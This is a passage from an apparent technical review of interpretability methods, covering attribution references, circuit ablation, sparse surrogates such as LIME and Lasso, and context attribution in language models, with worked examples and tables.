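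Optimal ablation predictably gives lower losses than mean ablation and resampling, because its constants are trained to make each circuit work. There are so many constants that they might even perform the task themselves. Li and Janson checked this with random circuits of 400 to 500 connections. The average loss under optimal ablation was 2.72, against 0.18 for an optimised circuit, so the constants cannot turn an arbitrary set of connections into a working circuit. Random circuits of the same kind had a loss of 4.53 under mean ablation, so the trained constants still removed about 40% of the loss.

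Li and Janson also compared the optimised circuits with circuits that other researchers had worked out by hand. On the names task, the best circuit of the same size had a loss only 29% lower than the manual one under optimal ablation. Under the other references, even circuits smaller than the manual one had losses 84 to 85% lower. Li and Janson argue that the manual circuits probably contain the important parts, so a measure is more believable if these circuits score close to the best on it.

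*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that argument. It tests whether circuits reproduce the model's mistakes as well as its correct answers. In the names task, the model makes a mistake when it prefers the giver's name to the recipient's. The table shows how often the manual circuit chose the same name as GPT-2-small.

| Replacement | Agreement when the model is right | Agreement when the model is wrong |
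|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| Resample | 91.2% | 40.6% |
| Optimal constant | 100.0% | 10.0% |

The optimal constants gave the best agreement on correct answers and the worst on errors. This is probably partly because errors are rare (225 of 26,000 prompts in one of the test sets), so failing to reproduce them adds little to the average loss that the constants are chosen to minimise. But the manual circuit is also incomplete. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 combinations of attention heads and word positions to it under mean ablation, the share of reproduced errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The circuit had left out computations that affect the model's choices, which makes its good rating under optimal ablation less reassuring.

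The pattern did not hold on a second task, completing the documentation of Python functions with a small four-layer model, where optimal constants gave the manual circuit the best agreement on both correct answers and errors. For newer models, including Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 2B, Zhang and colleagues used counterfactual replacements, so the detailed evidence for optimal ablation still comes mostly from the GPT-2 family, which is now seven years old.

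### References chosen for maximum uncertainty

A second criterion depends only on the model's output. A reference represents missing information if it leaves the model as uncertain as possible. Hanxiao Tan proposed such a reference for integrated gradients in 2023. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) goes further and specifies only the output, a probability of $1/C$ for each of $C$ classes, so the method has to find an input that produces it.

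The method starts at the original image and sets intermediate predictions between the model's actual output and the uniform one. It changes the image in small steps so that the model's output roughly follows these predictions. It then computes attributions along this path, as integrated gradients does along a straight line. An analyst can also replace the uniform prediction with a different target, such as a tie between "wolf" and "husky", which would help to explain why the model chose one over the other.

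However, an uncertain output doesn't imply an uninformative image. In a control experiment without smoothing, Martino and Tschiatschek found that the output could become much more uncertain while the image looked almost the same, with the animal still in it. The method had found a faint pattern that confused the network. They therefore penalise rough, speckled changes, and the attributions scored better with this penalty on most measures. But the penalty is an assumption about what images should look like, and the output criterion was meant to avoid that kind of choice.

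The search also often ends before the model's output reaches the target uniform distribution. For ResNet-50, the final output had an average KL divergence of 2.4 from uniform, even without the step-size limit that usually makes the mismatch worse. With 1,000 classes and natural logarithms, a completely certain prediction would have a divergence of 6.9. An analyst should report the search's endpoint, because the attributions add up to the difference in the model's output between the original image and that endpoint.

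Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six image networks. One test restores pixels in order of importance and checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the growth in the model's confidence. FRInGe had the best average score in this test on five of the networks. Blur Integrated Gradients, which uses a blurred reference, did best on the standard tests of pixel ranking, but those tests hid pixels by blurring them, which may have favoured it. FRInGe took 44 to 319 seconds per image, about 5 to 22 times as long as integrated gradients with 300 steps.

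Maximum uncertainty is also the wrong target when some classes are more common than others. In the earlier example where 60% of scans show a tumour, an output of 50% would count as evidence against one. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, starts from the better criterion. A replacement word $x'_i$ should leave the probability of the label where it was before anyone saw the word:

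$$p(y \mid x'_i) = p(y).$$

Lu's motivating example is the review "plot is fun but confusing", which a BERT model classifies as negative. Conditional sampling may replace "plot" with "practice". When "brief" also replaced the last word, the probability of "negative" was 0.51 for "practice is fun but brief" and 0.03 for "plot is fun but brief". "Plot" then seems to make the review more positive, but only because "practice" makes it more negative.

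Lu settles for maximum uncertainty to avoid estimating $p(y)$. Because a search would be slow, the method keeps ordinary random replacements and weights them by multiplying the model's output after the replacement by $\hat H(x'_i)$, the model's uncertainty about the label given the replacement word, on a scale from 0 to 1. This improved sufficiency and comprehensiveness on five text data sets for both marginal and conditional sampling.

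However, the weighting applies only to the output after the word is replaced, and the weights are not rescaled to average 1. Suppose the output is 0.8 both before and after a replacement whose weight is 0.5. The word made no difference, but its contribution in that draw is $0.8 - 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. Words that had no effect can therefore receive positive attributions, and the attributions no longer add up to a difference between two outputs of the model. The better test scores show that the ranking of words improved on those tests, but the sizes of the attributions are hard to interpret.

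### How the constant depends on the task and the loss

The optimal constant depends on the component, the task and the loss function. If the earlier model that outputs $A$ is given a task where $A$ is +1 on 90% of inputs, the best constant under squared loss is 0.8, and the gap falls from 1 to 0.36, although the model is the same. If we measure the absolute difference instead, the best constant is 1, and the model then behaves as though every input were of the common kind. This is spoofing by Li and Janson's definition, but it minimises the absolute difference because being wrong only on the rare inputs gives a lower average loss than using an intermediate value on all of them.

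Researchers train the constants for optimal ablation with different losses, so two papers can both report "optimal ablation" and have used different constants. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) uses the ordinary language-modelling loss on the task data. Li and Janson instead compare the ablated model's predictions with the original model's, because a comparison with correct answers can reward a circuit for doing better than the model it should explain.

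Because the method depends on a task, it is also awkward for explaining a single prediction. If the task contained only that one input, the best constant would be the component's own value, and the gap would always be zero. The analyst therefore has to choose a wider set of inputs, and that choice affects the answer. Computing Shapley values this way would also take more computation, since the best constants for one set of masked components are generally not the best for another, and each set would need its own search.

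Some critics would object that the search can pick a value that the component never takes, such as $a^* = 0$ in the second toy case. Li and Janson reply that it makes little sense to require values that occur in practice inside a network. The other neurons in a layer nearly determine the value of any one of them, so almost every replacement creates a combination that never occurs. In their view, the test should be whether the value gives later layers false information. They concede that some spoofing can remain, because a component that always carries exact information may have no value that means "unknown".

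A more basic limitation is that Li and Janson ask how well the model *could* do without a component, which may differ from how much the model relies on it. They acknowledge that optimal ablation might activate mechanisms that the model did not previously use for the task, but think this unlikely for complex tasks, because spare mechanisms would waste capacity. Yet for the names task, GPT-2-small has "backup name movers", attention heads that copy the name when the heads that normally do so are ablated. A small gap for one of the normal heads would show that the model can do well without it, but not that the model wasn't using it.

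Optimal ablation also excludes anything a component contributes equally to every input. If a component always outputs 5 and the model passes that number on, the optimal constant is 5 and the gap is zero, while zero ablation gives a squared error of 25. The component carries no information about the input, so a gap of zero is correct, but an engineer who wants to delete the component from the network needs to know the error under zero ablation.

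## The case for a reference that fits the question

An engineer who wants to delete a component needs a different reference from a researcher who wants to know what information it carries, because they are asking different questions. Some researchers think the right reference depends on the question for all explanations, so no reference is neutral and it is a mistake to look for one. For example, people who ask why a bank refused them a loan have another outcome in mind, such as a colleague's approval, and the reference should represent that outcome.

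### Why this rather than what?

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) draws on a finding from the social sciences that people explain an event P relative to another event Q that did not happen. An explanation answers the question "Why P rather than Q?", even if nobody mentions Q.

In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) give a psychological account of where Q comes from. They argue that people often judge an event against alternatives they construct afterwards from memory and imagination, rather than against prior expectations. For example, someone who knows that Marty is emotional and loved his aunt may be surprised when he does not cry at her funeral, even if he rarely cries and nobody else there is crying. Marty's average behaviour and the average mourner are both poor references here, because the observer is thinking of what Marty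 might have done that day. The imagined alternatives keep some features of the event fixed and change others.

Norm theory gives good reason to doubt that one reference, such as the column average, can suit every input and every user. But it describes how people think, and doesn't show that the alternatives that come to mind are the right ones for checking a model.

### Comparison groups

In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) apply this idea to Shapley values and show that several existing methods do the same calculation with different comparison groups. In one of their examples, a model that recommends applicants to a removal firm accepts every man and no woman, and 90% of the applicants are men. Kernel SHAP compares an accepted man with all applicants and gives his sex a credit of 0.1. IME, an older method, draws each value uniformly, so half of its references are women and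 the credit is 0.5. If we compared him only with rejected applicants, who are all women, the credit would be 1.

The 0.1 is an average of two very different answers, because his sex explains nothing when he is compared with another man and everything when he is compared with a woman. Merrick and Taly can also attach confidence intervals to marginal Shapley values, because these values are averages over single references. If the values from $N$ randomly drawn references have a standard deviation of $s$, an approximate 95% interval is the average plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{N}$. Here $s$ is 0.3, so 100 references give an interval of about ±0.06, which is wide for a value of 0.1.

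Conditional sampling doesn't fit this interpretation. The rows that match the input change with every mask, so no single group serves as the comparison.

### A worked loan example

Suppose a lender scores applicants on three columns of data and approves anyone with at least 50 points. One applicant scores 40, so the lender refuses her. The table uses invented numbers to compare her with the average of all applicants and with the average of those who scored just above 50.

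| Column | Points per unit | Applicant | All applicants | Just above the pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands of dollars) | 1 | 40 | 45 | 42 |
| Credit history (years) | 2 | 5 | 12 | 6 |
| Missed payments | −10 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Score | | 40 | 59 | 52 |

The score is linear, so a column's marginal Shapley value is its points per unit times the difference between the applicant's value and the group average. Compared with all applicants, her credit history contributes 2 × (5 − 12) = −14 points, her income −5 and her missed payment 0. Compared with those who just passed, her missed payment contributes −10 × (1 − 0.2) = −8 points, and the other two columns −2 each. The main reason for the refusal is a short credit history in the first comparison and a missed payment in the second, and both answers are correct.

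Neither comparison shows her what to change, although the second looks more useful to her because it shows how she differs from people who only just succeeded. She is 10 points short, and she could make that up with $10,000 more income, five more years of credit history or a clean payment record. We can work this out from the points and the pass mark, without a comparison group.

The choice of reference can matter legally. In the United States, Regulation B requires lenders to explain refusals of credit. *reg b adverse action*, a discussion on the BankersOnline forum, quotes the rule that the statement of reasons "must be specific and indicate the principal reason(s)". Telling applicants only that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. In our example, the principal reason depends on which comparison is used, and the quoted wording does not specify one.

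### Rational Shapley values

Watson (2022), in *Rational Shapley Values*, turns the choice of a comparison group into a formal procedure. The user specifies three things:

- the outcome to compare with, such as approval;
- the columns to hold fixed, such as age and sex;
- how the remaining columns may vary.

Cases that meet these conditions form what Watson calls a *relevant subspace*, and the Shapley values use only those cases as references.

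Watson tests this on German credit data, with a model that approves applicants whose predicted chance of success is at least 0.74. The average prediction is 0.70. For each of the 189 applicants between 0.70 and 0.74, ordinary Shapley values sum to between 0 and 0.04. These values explain why the applicants scored slightly above average, but the applicants want to know why they were rejected.

One of them, whom Watson calls Ruth, has a prediction of 0.73. Watson compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics. The length of her loan, about double the group's average, lowers her log odds by 0.115, while the amount she asked for raises them by 0.061. Watson concludes that she should consider a shorter loan. Her age has a larger negative effect, at −0.168, but she can't change it.

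The method also ranks comparison groups by how much they help the user make a decision. Let $u(a,h)$ be the value to the user of taking action $a$ if hypothesis $h$ is true. Let $a^*$ be the action that looks best after the user has seen the attributions $\phi$. The reward of an explanation is

$$\text{reward}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_h\big[u(a^*, h) \mid \phi\big],$$

where the user's beliefs after seeing $\phi$ supply the probabilities. The algorithm tries several groups and keeps the one with the highest reward. Watson claims that this gives the only additive method that satisfies the usual Shapley axioms and also maximises the reward. The proof assumes that if another group had a higher reward, the user must have specified the original group wrongly. But the definition of a relevant subspace doesn't mention rewards, so the assumption needs its own argument.

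The reward itself also has a problem. In one of Watson's examples, a defendant is deciding whether to sue the makers of COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. Suing is worth 5 to him if the tool is biased and −1 if it is not, and not suing is worth 0. If he believes the tool is biased with probability $p$, suing has an expected value of $5p - (1-p) = 6p - 1$. Suppose one comparison group moves $p$ to 0.8 and another moves it to 0.3. The rewards are 3.8 and 0.8, so the method picks the first group, whether or not the tool is biased. The reward therefore favours whatever makes his case look strongest, whereas a useful explanation should help him to sue when he has a good case and to avoid suing when he doesn't.

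### References from another class

For images, the natural contrast is often another class. *GANMEX* (Shih, Tien and Karnin, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that distinguishes apples, oranges and bananas. Apples and oranges are both round, so the answer to "Why an apple and not an orange?" should be colour. An all-zero reference cannot represent this contrast, and Shih and colleagues found that its attributions hardly changed when they chose a different class for comparison.

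Their method creates a realistic image that the classifier assigns to the rival class $c$ and that stays as close as possible to the original. Ideally, the reference is

$$r = \arg\min_{\tilde x}\,\big[\lVert x - \tilde x\rVert - \log R(\tilde x) - \log S_c(\tilde x)\big],$$

where $R$ is the probability that the image is realistic and $S_c$ is the classifier's probability for class $c$. A generative adversarial network approximates this. One part of the network generates images, another part tries to tell them from real ones, and the classifier that we want to explain judges their class. To explain why a digit is a 0 and not a 6, the method keeps the curve on the left, erases the top right and closes the lower loop.

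Integrated gradients assigns zero attribution to pixels that match the reference. This limitation is useful here because the two classes share those pixels.

Shih and colleagues tested the method on photographs made by pasting an object onto a background scene, with each pair of object and scene as a separate class. Their score is the average size of the attributions in the part that two classes share, divided by the average size in the part that differs. Lower scores are better, and a score of 1 means that the average size is the same in both parts. All the results in the table are for integrated gradients.

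| Reference | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Nearest training image from the rival class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images from the rival class | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

GANMEX has the best score in both columns. When only the scene differs, though, it is barely better than random images from the rival class, and its attributions still do not favour the scene. Copying the shared part of the picture also improves a reference's score, because it pushes the attributions there towards zero regardless of how the classifier works.

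A second test gives better evidence that the explanations depend on the classifier. Shih and colleagues replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time. With a reference of all zeros, the attribution maps still showed the outline of the digit, whereas the GANMEX maps changed. When they instead trained a separate network to classify the generated images, the maps stayed the same even after randomisation. A generator that doesn't use the classifier can therefore produce convincing contrasts that do little to explain the classifier.

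### Similar cases as references

Someone investigating an anomaly usually wants to know how it differs from similar cases. In *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data*, Noorchenarboo and Grolinger (2025) study models that predict a building's electricity use from the previous 48 hours and flag an anomaly when the prediction is far from the actual value. For each anomaly, they use the 100 most similar cases in the training data as the reference, giving more weight to columns that matter more overall.

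For one house, the model predicted 1.60 when the actual value was 4.75. The month and other date columns seemed most important when the references were chosen at random, but past consumption and the weather seemed most important when the references were similar cases. This makes sense because similar cases tend to come from similar times, so the date no longer distinguishes them from the anomaly.

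Noorchenarboo and Grolinger compared the two kinds of reference across ten models, five buildings and five explanation methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP. They measured how much the attributions varied from one anomaly to another. Using similar cases as the reference reduced this variation in all 25 combinations of building and method. The reductions ranged from 4% to 80%, with an average of 38%, and 15 of them were statistically significant.

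They interpret this as an improvement in stability, but different anomalies can have different causes, so some variation between their explanations is desirable. Similar cases also tend to have similar predictions, so the columns' attributions add up to a smaller total. Halving every attribution would halve the standard deviation without making the explanations more reliable. The experiment doesn't measure fidelity, so we can't conclude from it whether the new explanations describe the models better.

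Questions about discrimination need another kind of similar case. *FairSHAP* (Zhu, Bian and You, 2025) matches each person with the most similar person who has the same label but is, for example, of the other sex. It then calculates which columns contribute to the change in the model's output from switching the recorded sex.

### Choosing the group to get the answer

If the reference depends on the question, whoever frames the question can influence the answer. The lender in our example could avoid mentioning missed payments by comparing the applicant with everyone. Having many possible comparison groups makes this worse. With ten yes/no columns, an analyst who can require "yes" or "no" in each column, or leave it open, has $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ groups to choose from.

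Watson uses two diabetes patients, Bert and Ernie, to show how much the choice of reference can change an explanation. The two have identical medical data, but Bert won't give up carbohydrates and Ernie won't give up fat. When each is compared with a group that suits his preferences, body mass index gets a value of 95 for Bert and 43 for Ernie, while blood pressure gets 29 for Bert and 67 for Ernie. Watson regards this as a strength, because each man learns about a change he is willing to make. But the model gives both men the same prediction, so we can't learn anything about how it works from the difference.

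Watson gives three replies to the objection that users will find what they are looking for. First, the group they want may be empty. Second, if it contains only a few cases, the estimates will be unstable, and a statistical test should show this. Third, people will disagree about the right group, so they should state which one they used. The first two replies are weak for a large data set, where many convenient groups will contain plenty of cases.

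*Local Additive Feature Attribution* also recommends disclosure. The survey argues that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and it treats the reference as the answer to the question "Compared to what?" It proposes a ten-item reporting checklist so that studies publish their assumptions with their attributions.

This would show a reader that the lender compared the applicant with everyone, but not that comparing her with another group would have changed the main reason. The lender should also report a second reasonable comparison, and use the same groups for every applicant so that it cannot pick them case by case. In the loan example, the two lists would show the applicant that income is not the main reason in either comparison, and that the order of the other two reasons depends on the group.

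## Fixing the number of parts or charging for each one

After choosing a reference and running the model on the masked inputs, the analyst still has to decide how much of the result to show. A surrogate for a credit model with 200 columns can have 200 non-zero weights, far more than an applicant will read. The analyst can look for the best explanation that uses at most a set number of columns, such as five. Alternatively, the analyst can set a penalty per column and include a column only if it improves the fit by more than the penalty.

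### A limit or a price

Let $L(w)$ be the surrogate's error and $\|w\|_0$ the number of non-zero weights. The two problems are

$$\min_w L(w) \;\text{ subject to }\; \|w\|_0 \le K \qquad\text{and}\qquad \min_w\, L(w) + \lambda \|w\|_0 .$$

People who favour a limit want explanations to be short enough to understand. Ribeiro and colleagues, who use a limit in LIME, argue that nobody can make sense of a prediction from hundreds of weights. They suggest that $K$ could depend on how much the user can handle, or vary from one input to the next, although they kept it constant in their experiments. A limit also means the same thing for every model, whereas the effect of a penalty depends on the units of the output. If we express the output as a percentage instead of a probability, every squared error grows by a factor of 10,000, and the same $\lambda$ allows a much longer explanation.

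People who favour a penalty for each part point out that one prediction may depend on a single word and another on ten. A limit of five will leave out half of the second explanation, and will usually add four nearly irrelevant words to the first, because even a useless word tends to improve the fit a little by chance. With a penalty, the length adapts to the prediction. The length is also informative, since a one-word explanation means that no other word improved the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

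Both problems are hard to solve exactly. There are about 2.5 billion ways to choose five columns from 200. Lasso avoids the search by charging for the total size of the weights instead of their number:

$$\min_w\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean}\big[(f(z) - g(z'))^2\big] + \lambda \sum_i |w_i| .$$

This problem is convex, so a computer can solve it quickly. But a component with a large weight now incurs a larger penalty than one with a small weight.

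### Choosing with Lasso, then refitting

Lasso reduces every weight that it keeps. Suppose a surrogate has three components that vary independently and have the same scale (a variance of 1), with least-squares weights of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.05. We can then solve for each weight separately. If $\hat w_i$ is the least-squares weight, the Lasso weight is

$$w_i = \text{sign}(\hat w_i)\,\max\big(|\hat w_i| - \lambda,\, 0\big).$$

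With $\lambda = 0.10$, the weights become 0.40, 0.10 and 0. Lasso drops the least important component, as intended, but it also subtracts 0.10 from each of the other two weights. The first component now looks four times as important as the second, although the true ratio is 2.5.

LIME's procedure, *K-LASSO*, corrects this by using Lasso only to choose the components. It starts with a $\lambda$ so high that every weight is zero and gradually lowers it. The resulting series of solutions is called the Lasso path. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, describe an efficient way to follow it:

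1. Put the components on the same scale, set all weights to zero, and subtract the average from the model's outputs. What remains is the residual, the part that the surrogate doesn't yet explain.
2. Find the component most correlated with the residual and move its weight away from zero until another component is equally correlated.
3. Move both weights together until a third component catches up, and continue in this way. If a weight returns to zero, drop that component.

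K-LASSO stops when $K$ components have entered, discards their Lasso weights, and fits those components again by least squares. In the example, refitting the first two components restores the weights of 0.50 and 0.20. Any $\lambda$ between 0.05 and 0.20 selects these two components, as does $K = 2$, so in such a simple case it makes little difference whether the analyst sets $K$ or $\lambda$.

### A size that no price selects

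Limiting the number of components and penalizing each one can give different results when components work together. Suppose the best explanations with one, two and three components have losses of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.10. The table shows these losses plus a penalty of $\lambda$ per component.

| Components | Loss | Total at λ = 0.10 | Total at λ = 0.20 | Total at λ = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
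| 2 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 1.05 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Two components score better than one only if $\lambda$ is below 0.05, and better than three only if $\lambda$ is above 0.35. No value of $\lambda$ satisfies both conditions, so penalizing each component never selects two, whereas a limit of $K = 2$ does.

Someone who favours a penalty on each component could reply that the second one contributes too little. It reduces the loss by only 0.05, and any penalty low enough to justify including it would also justify including the third, which reduces the loss by another 0.35. This argument holds if the reader has room for three components. If a form has space for only two reasons, the two-component explanation is the best one available, and the analyst needs a limit on the number of components to find it.

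This can't happen when we fit a linear surrogate by least squares to independent components. Each component then reduces the squared error by an amount that doesn't depend on the others, so the gains shrink if we add the best ones first. But it can happen when we measure sufficiency, for example if a language model must combine two sentences to answer a question. Adding one sentence may then achieve almost nothing until we add the other.

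### Penalties and fixed areas in image masks

For images, the size of an explanation is the area it covers. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for a small region whose removal makes the network stop recognising an object. They let each entry $m_u$ of the mask take any value from 0 (fully blurred) to 1 (unchanged), which allows them to improve the mask by gradient descent. As Covert and colleagues point out, this replaces a count of hidden pixels with a sum, much as Lasso does for weights. With $f_c$ as the probability of the object's class, the objective is

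$$\min_m\; \lambda_1 \sum_u (1 - m_u) + \lambda_2 \sum_u |\nabla m_u|^{\beta} + f_c(\text{image masked by } m).$$

The first term penalizes hiding part of the image. Fong and Vedaldi used a coarse mask of 28 × 28 entries and set $\lambda_1$ to 0.0001, so hiding a tenth of the image adds a penalty of about 0.008. Hiding that much is worthwhile only if it reduces the class probability by more than the penalty.

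The second term penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring entries. Without enough smoothing, the search finds patterns that confuse the network. In one case, the mask was supposed to remove a pole but instead produced sharp, unnatural shapes in the sky. To make such patterns harder to find, Fong and Vedaldi also shift the image by a few pixels at random during the search.

In *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019) argue that the terms of their own 2017 objective (the class score, the area of the mask and its smoothness) are "not commensurate". Different values of $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ give different masks, and there is no clear way to compare the masks. They therefore fix the visible area at a share $a$ of the picture and search for the smooth mask that gives the highest class score. They repeat this for areas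 from 5% to 80%, which shows how the score depends on the size of the explanation.

Gradient descent can't easily enforce an exact area, so Fong and colleagues sort the mask's entries by size and compare them with their target values. For ten pixels and an area of 20%, the targets are eight zeros and two ones. A mask with 0.2 everywhere has the right total, but its squared distance from the target is 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6, so the method rejects it. They add this distance to the objective as another weighted penalty, but make the weight so large that the mask has to meet the target almost exactly. The weight's precise value then has little effect.

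Fixing the area still leaves some arbitrary choices. *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022) calls direct control of size the method's main advantage, but notes that the masks are still extremely smooth, so they can't closely follow a thin object like a pole. The method also looks for the highest score rather than one that matches the score for the full picture. For a photograph of a porcupine, showing about 15% of the picture gave a higher score than showing all of it.

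### Sparse surrogates for a language model's context

People often give a language model documents and ask it a question about them. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use a sparse surrogate to find out which sentences led to the response. Their method has four steps:

1. Remove each sentence with probability 1/2 and record the probability $p$ that the model would give its original response.
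2. Repeat this with new random selections, usually 32 to 256 times. Each repetition is called an ablation.
3. Convert each probability to its logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which can take any value and so suits a linear surrogate better.
4. Fit the logits with Lasso, using a fixed penalty of 0.01, and use the weights as the sentences' scores.

ContextCite is similar to LIME, but it gives all samples equal weight and uses a Lasso penalty instead of a fixed limit on the number of parts. It doesn't refit the coefficients afterward, so the penalty leaves them somewhat too small.

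Sparsity helps here mainly by saving computation. In one example, the context has 98 sentences and the surrogate needs only 32 ablations. Least squares could not determine 98 weights from 32 results, because infinitely many sets of weights would fit the results perfectly. Lasso can estimate the weights if most of the true ones are near zero. In theory, the number of ablations needed grows in proportion to $k \log d$, where $d$ is the number of sentences and $k$ is the number that matter. Going from 98 sentences to 872, the most in any of the test contexts, would multiply the number of ablations by only about 1.5 if $k$ stayed the same.

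Cohen-Wang and colleagues checked whether $k$ is small by removing one sentence at a time. In news summaries and answers to questions, usually only a few sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more when removed. They also measured the surrogate's error on ablations not used to fit it. Lasso became accurate after only a few ablations, while least squares needed more.

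With 32 ablations, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on attention, gradients or similarity of meaning. It also gave the planted instruction the highest score in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. In 20 handwritten attacks on Phi-3-mini, the instruction ranked first 90% of the time and in the top three every time, so a limit of three parts would have been safer than a limit of one.

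The method was less accurate with single words as components. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a statement may depend on many words, and words depend on each other more than sentences do. Removing whole sentences can also change the meaning of the remaining ones. For example, if the sentence that introduces a man is removed, a later "he" may refer to someone else.

Repeated information is a more serious problem. Suppose ten sentences all contain the answer, and the model needs only one of them. A random ablation has a 1 in 1,024 chance of removing all ten, so there is a 97% chance that none of 32 ablations does. The response then stays equally likely in all 32, and all ten sentences get a score of zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend checking the surrogate on a few extra ablations, but these would almost certainly miss the problem too, because each also removes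 about half of the sentences. An analyst who suspects repetition should test the effect of removing all the similar sentences together.

### Later work on context attribution

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the same Lasso surrogate, with the same penalty, to score individual tokens. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, replace the surrogate. A language model proposes up to ten sets of sentences to cite for each statement, and the method picks the set $E$ with the highest value of

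$$\log p(\text{statement} \mid E) - \log p(\text{statement} \mid \text{context without } E).$$

The formula rewards both sufficiency and comprehensiveness but doesn't penalize length, so Chuang and colleagues exclude sets of more than 384 tokens unless the set is a single sentence. The table shows how other limits affect results on questions that require information from several documents. Recall measures how fully the citations support a statement, precision measures how many of them are relevant, and F1 combines the two. The lengths are averages over a wider set of tasks.

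| Limit (tokens) | Recall | Precision | F1 | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65.8 | 78.8 | 66.4 | 84.5 |
| 384 | 67.2 | 81.0 | 68.8 | 93.4 |
| 512 | 67.0 | 82.2 | 68.5 | 99.2 |
| None | 67.9 | 79.3 | 68.1 | 121.9 |

The exact limit mattered little here, except that 256 tokens was too strict. Length mattered more when Chuang and colleagues trained a model to prefer the selected citations. These tended to be slightly longer than the rejected ones, so the model learned to cite more text instead of better text. Its citations grew to 153 tokens on average and its F1 fell to 60.5. When they padded the rejected citations with random nearby sentences, so that length no longer distinguished the two groups, F1 rose to 71.5.

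Across five data sets, ContextCite had an average F1 of 64.3 with 32 ablations and 68.9 with 256, while the best version of SelfCite reached 79.1. These scores are based on GPT-4o's judgments of whether the cited sentences supported each statement, whereas ContextCite is meant to find the sentences that caused the model to make it. SelfCite's higher score therefore doesn't show that it is more faithful to the model. If the model misreads a sentence and makes a false statement, ContextCite should point to that sentence, and the benchmark would count that citation as an error.

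*Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite to long conversations with AI agents, using 64 ablations. ContextCite handled the structure of the conversation well but often missed distant sources, while a search for similar text had the opposite problem. *Tokengeist* suggests that ContextCite likely missed distant sources because its surrogate is sparse. This is plausible, because an early message may affect the answer only weakly and through later messages, and Lasso sets weak effects to zero.

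Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, argue that sparse surrogates have no formal guarantee of accuracy and can fail when parts of the context interact. They instead estimate the effect of removing each part individually. With high probability, their algorithm estimates all these effects to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$. The number of model evaluations it needs grows as $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, regardless of the context's length.

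The guarantee depends on a condition called *stability*. The method gradually reduces the model's attention to each part, and stability means, roughly, that the more complicated effects of this reduction are small. Liaw and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-1B behaved consistently with this condition, but they note that some ways of reducing a part's influence may violate it. The method also needs derivatives from inside the model, which users of a commercial system usually cannot get. It doesn't solve the problem of repeated information either, because the true effect of removing one of two equivalent sentences may be zero.

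### Lists that change from run to run

LIME draws its masks at random, so a second run can produce a different list. Zhou and colleagues ran it 100 times on one prediction by a random forest that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. Each run used 1,000 samples and selected five measurements, but only three measurements appeared consistently across the runs.

The cause is a close race at one of the steps on the Lasso path. When two components are almost equally correlated with the residual, chance decides which one enters. Their method, S-LIME, therefore tests each choice before accepting it. Let $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ be the correlations of the two leading candidates with the residual, $n$ the number of samples, and $\hat s^2$ the estimated variance of the difference for a single sample. The lead is large enough if

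$$\hat c_1 - \hat c_2 > Z_\alpha \sqrt{\frac{2\hat s^2}{n}},$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% risk that a new run would reverse the order. The factor of 2 is there because both the current run and the new one are subject to chance. If the lead is too small, S-LIME calculates how many samples it needs and starts again. For example, if the risk with 1,000 samples is 20%, it needs about 3,800.

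Zhou and colleagues compared the lists from 20 runs of each method using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of components that two lists share by the number that appear in either. An index of 1 means the lists always contain the same components. They also tested a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 25 measurements at 24 time points. The table shows the results for the tumour and one sepsis patient.

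| Length of list | LIME, tumour | S-LIME, tumour | LIME, sepsis | S-LIME, sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

For the tumour, LIME always found the same top two measurements but often swapped their order, so the list is stable with a limit of $K = 2$ but not with $K = 1$. An analyst can look for a clear gap between two neighbouring components and end the list there.

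A penalty for each component has a similar weakness. A component whose weight is close to $\lambda$ will appear in some runs and not in others, so even the length of the list can change. More samples help in both cases unless two components are exactly tied. S-LIME therefore caps the sample size (10,000 for the tumour and 100,000 for sepsis). Reporting a tie would be more honest than letting chance break it.

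A stable list can still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn that a linear surrogate with a few components may not suit a recurrent network at all, in which case S-LIME would reliably return the same poor explanation.

### Interactions that no short list of parts can express

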